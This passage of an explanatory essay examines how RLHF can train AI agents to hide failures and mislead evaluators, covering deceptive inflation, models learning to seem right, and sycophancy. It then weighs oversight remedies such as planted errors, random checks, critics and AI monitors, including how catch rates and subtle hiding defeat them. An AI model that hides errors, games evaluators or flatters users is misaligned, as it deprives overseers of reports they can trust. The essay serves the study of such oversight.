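This evaluator is already very suspicious, but RLHF still teaches the agent to hide its errors. RLHF would stop teaching this only if the evaluator thought a silent log was more than 83% likely to hide a failure. If hiding a failure lost an extra 45 points instead of 1, that threshold would drop to just over 10%. But an evaluator who never thinks of hidden errors effectively assigns them a probability of zero, so it makes no difference how bad a hidden failure would be.

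Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". The evaluator overestimates the agent's work by more than if the agent had behaved as well as possible, and so rates it higher. The opposite problem is "overjustification", in which an agent does less valuable work but avoids being underestimated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

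They prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that is not truly the best, at least one of these problems must be present. The proof starts from an equation that holds for any behaviour:

average overestimate − average underestimate = perceived value − true value

Suppose RLHF prefers some worse behaviour to the best one. The worse behaviour has a lower true value and a perceived value at least as high, so the right-hand side is larger for it than for the best behaviour. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which is possible only if the evaluator overestimates more or underestimates less. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

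Too much suspicion also does harm, as in overjustification. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. But stopping leaves a silent log, and an evaluator who is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure values it at −4.4. Openly trying to install CUDA has a true average value of only −2.5, but the evaluator rates it above stopping, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt installations that will probably fail.

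Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluators don't calculate averages over every possible course of events. They tested their predictions only on a simulated evaluator and these small tasks. But they regard their assumptions as optimistic and expect the problems with real people to be at least as bad.

### How much suspicion makes honesty pay

In the CUDA example, a real success always appears in the log. Many reports are less informative, because a false claim of success can look identical to a true one. An invented example, not taken from Lang and colleagues, shows the effect of suspicion in that case.

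A task fails 40% of the time. An honest agent admits its failures, while a hiding agent always reports success. A success is worth 1, an admitted failure 0 and a hidden failure −1, so the honest agent's true average is 0.6 and the hiding agent's is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. But an evaluator who believes every report gives the honest agent an average of 0.6 and the hiding agent an average of 1.

Now suppose the evaluator suspects, with probability q, that any clean report hides a failure. A clean report is then worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1), or 1 − 2q. The honest agent files a clean report 60% of the time and the hiding agent files one every time, so suspicion multiplies both scores by the same factor:

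| Suspicion of a clean report (q) | Honest agent's score | Hiding agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.12 | −0.20 |

The honest agent scores higher only when the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 50%. But at that level of suspicion, an admitted failure, which scores 0, also scores higher than any clean report, so an agent's best strategy is to fail openly every time.

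At 40%, the evaluator correctly scores the hiding agent at 0.2, but wrongly applies the same suspicion to the honest agent. An evaluator who knew how each agent behaved would give the honest agent 0.6 and the hiding agent 0.2, and so rank them correctly. Lang and colleagues prove this in general for an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the model behaves, though they call this case unrealistic.

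Checking reports can provide that evidence. Suppose the evaluator trusts clean reports by default but catches a share *a* of hidden failures and scores each of them −P. The average score for a hidden failure is then

(1 − a) × 1 + a × (−P)

An admitted failure scores 0, so hiding a failure scores worse on average than admitting it when the catch rate *a* is greater than 1/(1 + P), where P is the penalty for a caught failure. If a caught failure scores its true value of −1, the evaluator has to catch more than half of hidden failures. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, P must exceed about 6.4.

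The catch rate depends on how many evaluators consider that a failure might be hidden. In the invented example near the start, a reminder could raise the catch rate from 8% to as much as 40%. The same increase here would lower the penalty needed from 11.5 to 1.5.

Heavy penalties are hard to apply in the usual form of RLHF, because evaluators who pick the better of two outputs can't express how bad the other is. If they compare an output that admits a failure with one that hides a failure, and catch the hidden failure 13.6% of the time, they prefer the output that hides it the other 86.4% of the time. Training then favors hiding failures until evaluators catch more than half of them, unless the developer gives extra weight to the caught cases.

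These thresholds ignore false alarms, which do more harm when penalties are heavy. With a penalty of 6.4, if an evaluator wrongly penalised about 14% of true successes, succeeding would score no better on average than admitting failure.

The thresholds also assume that all hidden failures are equally easy to catch. Suppose the penalty is 2, and an agent hides half of its failures clumsily and half subtly. The evaluator catches 60% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The average catch rate of 35% is just above the threshold of 33%, so training would seem to discourage hiding. But a clumsily hidden failure scores −0.8 on average and a subtly hidden one scores 0.7. Training would remove the clumsy hiding and keep the subtle kind, and the catch rate would fall to 10%. Developers who measure the catch rate before training may therefore overestimate how much evaluators will catch afterwards.

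### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

A developer who knew what an evaluator believed on seeing each log could infer from the ratings what the evaluator actually values, and train the model on that. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck.

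The correction failed in the CUDA case shown in the first table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't show how much the evaluator values each kind of success separately. Training may overvalue success with suppressed errors, in which case the agent still learns to suppress them.

Lang and Forré make the idea more realistic with the earlier formula, which uses a few features of the behaviour instead of every possible course of events. In the grasping example, a developer who knows that the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball can treat the high rating as evidence that grasping is good. Training can then reward actual grasping instead of a hand in front of the ball.

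Working out what an evaluator values from their ratings requires knowing how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present in each observation, and how strongly it is present in reality. Each rating then gives an equation, and solving the equations shows how much the evaluator values each feature. Several solutions may fit the ratings equally well. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur can be written as a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs across all observations, where the weights may be negative.

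Extra knowledge about the evaluator can also remove ambiguity from the ratings. In one of their examples, a hand moves around a small grid and earns a reward for pressing a button, but the evaluator sees the grid only from below. The ratings are ambiguous if the developer allows that the evaluator might value mirror-image scenes differently, but not if the developer assumes that orientation doesn't matter to the evaluator.

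Lang and Forré admit that nobody can list all the features a real evaluator has in mind. They show that a substitute list can be good enough if it leaves no ambiguity and a linear formula can translate its features into the evaluator's. They suggest building the list from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary, and their paper doesn't test it on real feedback.

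It would be particularly difficult to learn what an unsuspecting evaluator values. Suppose one of the features is "the agent hid a failure", and the evaluator never believes that it is present. Its believed strength is then zero in every rating, so the ratings are the same whether the evaluator would mind a hidden failure a little or a lot. Lang and Forré's equations imply that no number of such ratings is enough to work out how bad the evaluator thinks hiding is. The developer would need another source of information, such as ratings of reports in which someone has pointed out the hidden failure.

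### What happened when researchers trained models this way

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained one small open model to read a long text, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs.

The training reward for the questions came from a second model that imitated human judgements. The reward for the programs depended on passing the two simplest tests in a collection of programming problems, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. New evaluators (35 freelancers for the questions and 10 students for the programs) then judged outputs from before and after training.

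| Task | Wrong outputs judged correct before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

After training, the models' answers and programs were correct hardly more often than before. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests more often. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the collection.

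Wen and colleagues asked the evaluators to decide whether each output was correct and paid them more for right decisions. Everyone first practised on ten outputs, and the researchers dropped people who blindly agreed with the model. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and Wen and colleagues don't describe any warning that a model might have learned to seem right. Like the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues, these evaluators had reason to look for mistakes but not for manipulation.

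Evaluators also had only three minutes to answer a question about a text of several thousand words, and ten minutes to check a program. These limits probably caused many of their mistakes, but they can't explain the increase by themselves, because they were the same before and after training. Evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds compared with 540). Time pressure may still have made the increase larger, since a program that is harder to read takes longer to check. A group without a time limit would have shown how much time pressure mattered.

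Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct rather than seeming correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The training code cut off most of each text, leaving 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward model was given none of the text. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

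They then switched to a newer model, supplied the full texts, and made some smaller changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but the other changes also helped to stop accuracy from falling.

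Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training set-ups (Wen and colleagues had used two reward models for the questions), and they didn't repeat the tests on people. The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

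Wen and colleagues replied there that cutting off long texts is common in this kind of training, and that they had withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This is partly fair, since evaluators who see too little are the problem that Lang and colleagues describe. But even a hurried evaluator can check something, and a model in ordinary training can usually earn some reward by being right. The 24.1 points show what can happen when a model is rewarded only for seeming right, so they are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. The 18.3 points are better evidence that training can make errors harder to catch, but they come from ten evaluators and one small model that is now far out of date.

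Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in real products, although those had learned from users' ratings rather than from paid evaluators. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The paper also cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Anthropic says the most advanced models are known to exploit biases in reward models, and that this contributes to flattery.

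Some people who reward flattery may recognise it and like it anyway. A warning about manipulation would probably not change their ratings.

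## Ways to put the possibility before the overseer

Evaluators can penalise a hidden failure only if they look for it. A single warning at the start of a job, like the disclaimer in the experiment by Li and colleagues, does little to make them look. Airports and audit firms have a similar difficulty because most of their staff rarely encounter bombs or fraud, so they have tried to build reminders into the work.

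### Planted test items

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The software does this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an image. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without that image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many inserted images.

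One aim is to counter the low-prevalence effect by making threats less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one block, the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and usually showed the students afterwards where it was. They then compared hits on the ordinary displays with and without these planted ones:

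| Experiment | Target | Hits without planted displays | Hits with planted displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking (32 people) | Both letters | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Feedback (81 people) | Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Feedback (81 people) | Letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% (could be chance) |

False alarms hardly changed. Planted displays helped even when the students got no feedback on them, so Becker and colleagues think they work mainly by making targets seem more common. But when every planted target was the same letter, students became no better at finding the other target letter. Eye-tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain this.

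If this carries over to AI oversight, planting destructive commands would keep people looking for destructive commands but do little to help them notice a slanted recommendation. Planted displays were also much more common in these experiments than at any airport, making up a quarter of the total.

Planted items can also increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes two experiments modelled on Australian breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted images, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. With blurred discs that imitated tumours, both hits and false alarms rose, and sensitivity stayed about the same. There were only 14 first readers, so a modest gain in sensitivity could have gone undetected.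 Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their students hardly ever raised any, and they note that an increase might be more likely in harder searches. Checking whether an AI output has been manipulated is probably one of those harder searches.

The effect also has to be renewed. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners did better on a batch of bags with many weapons, and continued to do better when weapons became rare again. According to research cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the benefit of such a batch wears off within a few dozen images.

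A screener's success at finding planted images is a fair indication of whether they would find a real threat. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more planted images were more likely to pass the covert tests. But they found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the planted images.

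Lack of realism may explain part of this gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and about a third looked unrealistic. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A company that planted manipulated outputs would likewise have to make them resemble real ones, or it would overestimate how well its overseers detect manipulation.

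Buser and colleagues had no usable false alarm data, because the system counted all rejected bags together, including those rejected for carrying too much liquid. The airport figures therefore cannot show whether planting improves screeners' judgement or just makes them stop more bags.

Planting images also does not keep screeners fully alert. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) cites a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes, and then got worse at an increasing rate. The European Union limits each session at the X-ray screen to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. Planted items can, however, reveal when attention has lapsed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents'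 output and giving an overseer who misses them a break, a different task or more training.

Planting test items works best for people who make many small decisions. Buser and colleagues found that a rough measure of one screener's performance took about 100 planted images, and a measure with consequences for the screener took about 200. At the airport's planting rate of 2.9%, a person would have to judge some 3,400 items to see 100 planted ones. That would take someone who approves 50 commands a day about 14 working weeks. The code reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues averaged fewer than 30 reviews in seven months, so at that rate most of them would have seen one planted change or none.

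Staff may also dislike being tested. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to rate people's performance.

### A duty to suspect

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, mostly using evidence supplied by the company's managers. *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised fraud standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, distinguishes fraud from error by intent. It warns that procedures that are good at finding errors may fail to find fraud. Similarly, an overseer who checks an agent's code only for mistakes may miss deliberate manipulation.

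The standard requires auditors to maintain "professional skepticism" throughout the audit, which includes recognising that fraud could have distorted the accounts. Auditors must investigate when managers give inconsistent answers or a document may not be authentic. They must also compare managers' earlier estimates with what happened, even if nothing looks wrong. According to the audit blog Ciferi, the revision removes a principle that had allowed auditors to accept records as genuine.

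A rule that makes auditors consider whether fraud has occurred does not ensure that they judge it well. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, with 31 auditors who had an average of 24 years of experience. Each auditor read four chief executives' answers to analysts' questions about their companies' results, and judged whether the results were fraudulent. All of the auditors knew that half of the companies in the pool were linked to fraud, but they did no better than chance on the fraudulent companies unless the researchers had also told them that liars often feel discomfort and that negative emotion can be a sign of deception.

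With that instruction, auditors judged the fraudulent companies more accurately and were better at identifying the sentences about the fraud. They were right about more than half of the honest companies both with and without it, so it is unlikely that they had just begun to accuse everyone. The auditors were already considering fraud, so the instruction acted on the second step. An overseer could not reuse this clue, because a language model's text may not show any discomfort, but would probably benefit from an equally specific one.

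Using the clue also took skill. The University of Illinois reports that audit students who received the same instruction still did no better than chance. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, says in the university's account that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none, and learn over time not to "cry wolf".

Hobson and colleagues describe why auditors learn this. Suspicion takes time and strains relations with the client, and supervisors have been found to give lower ratings to subordinates who act on it. Auditors may face a penalty for missing a fraud but get little reward for finding one. Code reviewers who hold up a release over an unfounded suspicion may well learn the same lesson.

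American standards also require audit teams to discuss how fraud might have happened. In *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment*, teams came up with fewer ideas overall than their members had produced alone, but more good ones, and they rated the risk of fraud higher afterwards. Because the discussion takes place before anyone has seen a suspicious entry, it affects whether auditors notice one. Its quality depends on who runs it. *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* found that quality varied considerably across 179 real audits. In a field experiment, *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming*, guidance for the partners who led these sessions was associated with more scepticism and more newly identified fraud risks.

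All of this evidence is about ideas, attitudes and ratings, and a team can list many risks without finding any fraud. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* has the same limitation. In its audit game, participants who received no prompt concentrated on accounts labelled high-risk. When asked to think about how managers would anticipate and respond to an audit, participants did more work and spent almost all of the extra effort on accounts labelled low-risk. That effort is mostly wasted unless managers hide fraud where auditors rarely look.

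A formal risk assessment can reduce suspicion. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, auditors given a low assessment of fraud risk were less sceptical during their work than auditors given no assessment. A company that labels some of an agent's tasks "low risk" may similarly lead its overseers to check those tasks less carefully.

### An assigned critic

Another way to raise the possibility of manipulation is to assign someone to argue against the output. *Fraud brainstorming group composition in auditing* offers some evidence for this. Audit groups in which a minority of members were highly sceptical by temperament produced more ideas about possible fraud than groups with no such members, but groups with a sceptical majority did not. The less sceptical members also tended to regard the sceptic as the best member of the group, which suggests that one dissenter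 need not harm cooperation.

An AI system can play this role for every output at little cost. Debate gives the judge such an opponent. In the studies by Recchia and colleagues, reading an argument for each answer seemed to help people catch the model's errors, but a list of questions for checking its answer did not. The critic probably has to raise a specific objection that the overseer can check, and it should not be the system that produced the output.

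In a visual search experiment by Becker and colleagues, people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, disappeared, and people frequently picked the target when there was one. In a second experiment, people picked an item and then decided whether it really was a target. The effect returned at the second decision. These results suggest that a critic can put the most suspicious part of an output in front of an overseer, but the overseer may still dismiss it because such objections usually turn out to be wrong.

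How often a critic's objections are wrong depends partly on whether the critic may stay silent. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are manipulated. If the critic must object to every output, the overseer can learn only from the content of an objection, not from the fact that it was made. Now suppose that the critic may pass, and that it finds the real fault in 8 of the manipulated outputs and invents a fault in 10% of the genuine ones. The overseer then receives 107 objections, of which 8 are valid. Checking these at five minutes each would take about nine hours, compared with 83 hours for 1,000 objections. However, two manipulated outputs would arrive without an objection, and the critic's silence may make the overseer trust them more.

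An invented fault does less harm if the overseer can quickly check whether it is real. The overseer can check "the log shows no test run at this step" in a moment, but has no way to resolve the doubt raised by "the tone seems evasive."

### AI overseers

An AI overseer can check every output for manipulation without its attention lapsing. This largely solves the problem of overseers failing to consider the possibility, and it may be one reason Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But judging whether an account of the work is honest is a different task from recognising a destructive command.

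The scalable oversight experiments give some reason to worry about honesty. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to, and they followed a model's preferred answer more often when they heard no opponent. The judges seem to have been inclined to believe what they were told, but it could also be that they couldn't check the claims.

The two explanations predict different effects from an instruction to be suspicious. In an invented example, an AI judge flags 15% of lies and 5% of honest statements as lies, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.6. Telling it to be suspicious lowers its criterion for calling a statement a lie but leaves its sensitivity unchanged, so it now flags 45% of lies and about 23% of honest statements. On a test in which half the statements are lies, its accuracy rises from 55% to 61%, and the instruction seems to have worked. If only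 1% of statements are lies, its accuracy falls from 94% to 77%.

Better evidence would help an AI overseer more than greater suspicion would. Levine calls fact-checking the gold standard for determining whether information is accurate, and software can do some kinds of it easily. An AI overseer could compare an agent's report with the log of its actions line by line, which few people would have the patience to do.

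A second AI system adds less protection if it shares the first one's blind spots. The same problem affects human readers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research on double reading which found that when one person missed a target, the other often did too, although Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed. Two copies of one model would probably miss the same things far more often than two people would. If two overseers each miss 20% of manipulated outputs, both miss only 4% when their misses are independent, but the full 20% when they always miss the same ones.

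People would still have to oversee the AI overseer. They would see even fewer manipulated outputs, because the AI overseer would already have removed the obvious ones. The low-prevalence effect would then make the rest easier to miss.

### Random in-depth checks

Random checks, unlike these remedies, do not rely on a person or system reacting to what they are shown. The organisation picks some outputs at random and examines them thoroughly, however harmless they look. Airports do something similar where national rules require staff to search a fixed percentage of bags by hand.

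If outputs are selected for checking at random, the overseer does not have to suspect manipulation first, but the check must still be able to detect it. At the University of Reading, a moderator reviewed a random selection of the scripts that nobody had flagged, but reading an essay a second time provides little more evidence than reading it once. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the raw logs to see whether the agent's summary matches what it did. They also suggest giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they report that they could not complete them.

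Random checks also help estimate how common manipulation is, which an honest briefing needs to include. Suppose a thorough check detects four out of five manipulated outputs, and 300 checks find nothing. If 1.25% of outputs were manipulated, 300 checks would find nothing only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. The estimate depends on the four-out-of-five detection rate, which an organisation can test by planting manipulated outputs, but only for the kinds of manipulation it has thought to plant.

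In training, a small number of thorough checks can do more than many shallow ones. A hidden failure has a negative average score when the catch rate exceeds 1/(1 + P), where P is the penalty for a caught failure. If evaluators check 5% of outputs and detect 80% of the hidden failures among them, the catch rate is 4%, and the penalty must exceed 24. A penalty this large would do serious harm if false alarms were frequent, but only checked outputs can produce them. If evaluators wrongly flag 1% of the true successes they check, a success still scores about 0.99 out of 1 on average. The disadvantage is noisy training, because the model would learn from a few very large penalties.

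Random checks give little protection against a single disastrous action, because checking 5% of actions leaves 95% unchecked. An overseer has to check every irreversible action before the agent takes it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents should need explicit verification before they take a consequential step, and that reviewers should see related actions together as one unit of work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so grouping actions may at least lead reviewers to pay more attention.

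### Suspicion as procedure

One objection to most of these remedies is that nobody can work well while permanently suspicious, because it is tiring and spoils the benefit of an assistant whose output is nearly always honest. The experience of the auditors who became reluctant sceptics supports this objection. Users may also resist the remedies, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like a system less when it discourages them from over-relying on it.

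Defenders of these remedies can reply that procedures can largely replace suspicion. Someone who compares past estimates with outcomes because the rules require it is not accusing anyone, and passengers rarely take a random search as an insult. Mitchell and colleagues argue that planted errors, audits, breaks and rotating tasks still work when an overseer's judgement is failing, because they do not depend on it. Planted items may also make dull work more interesting. Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners found their task more engaging with threat image projection, and airports using it detected more threats than airports without it.

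The reply is convincing about the decision to look, but less so about what happens next. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which the procedure had every auditor use a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the analysis themselves, 54% said that more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's managers, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it from someone else.

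An overseer who runs a check that someone else designed is in the position of the second group. It may help if overseers design some of the checks themselves and write down beforehand which results would make them stop an output. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's. They also recommend that the person who approves an output not benefit from its approval. A programmer with a deadline has more reason than a colleague without one to explain away a mismatch between an agent's report and its log instead of asking about it.
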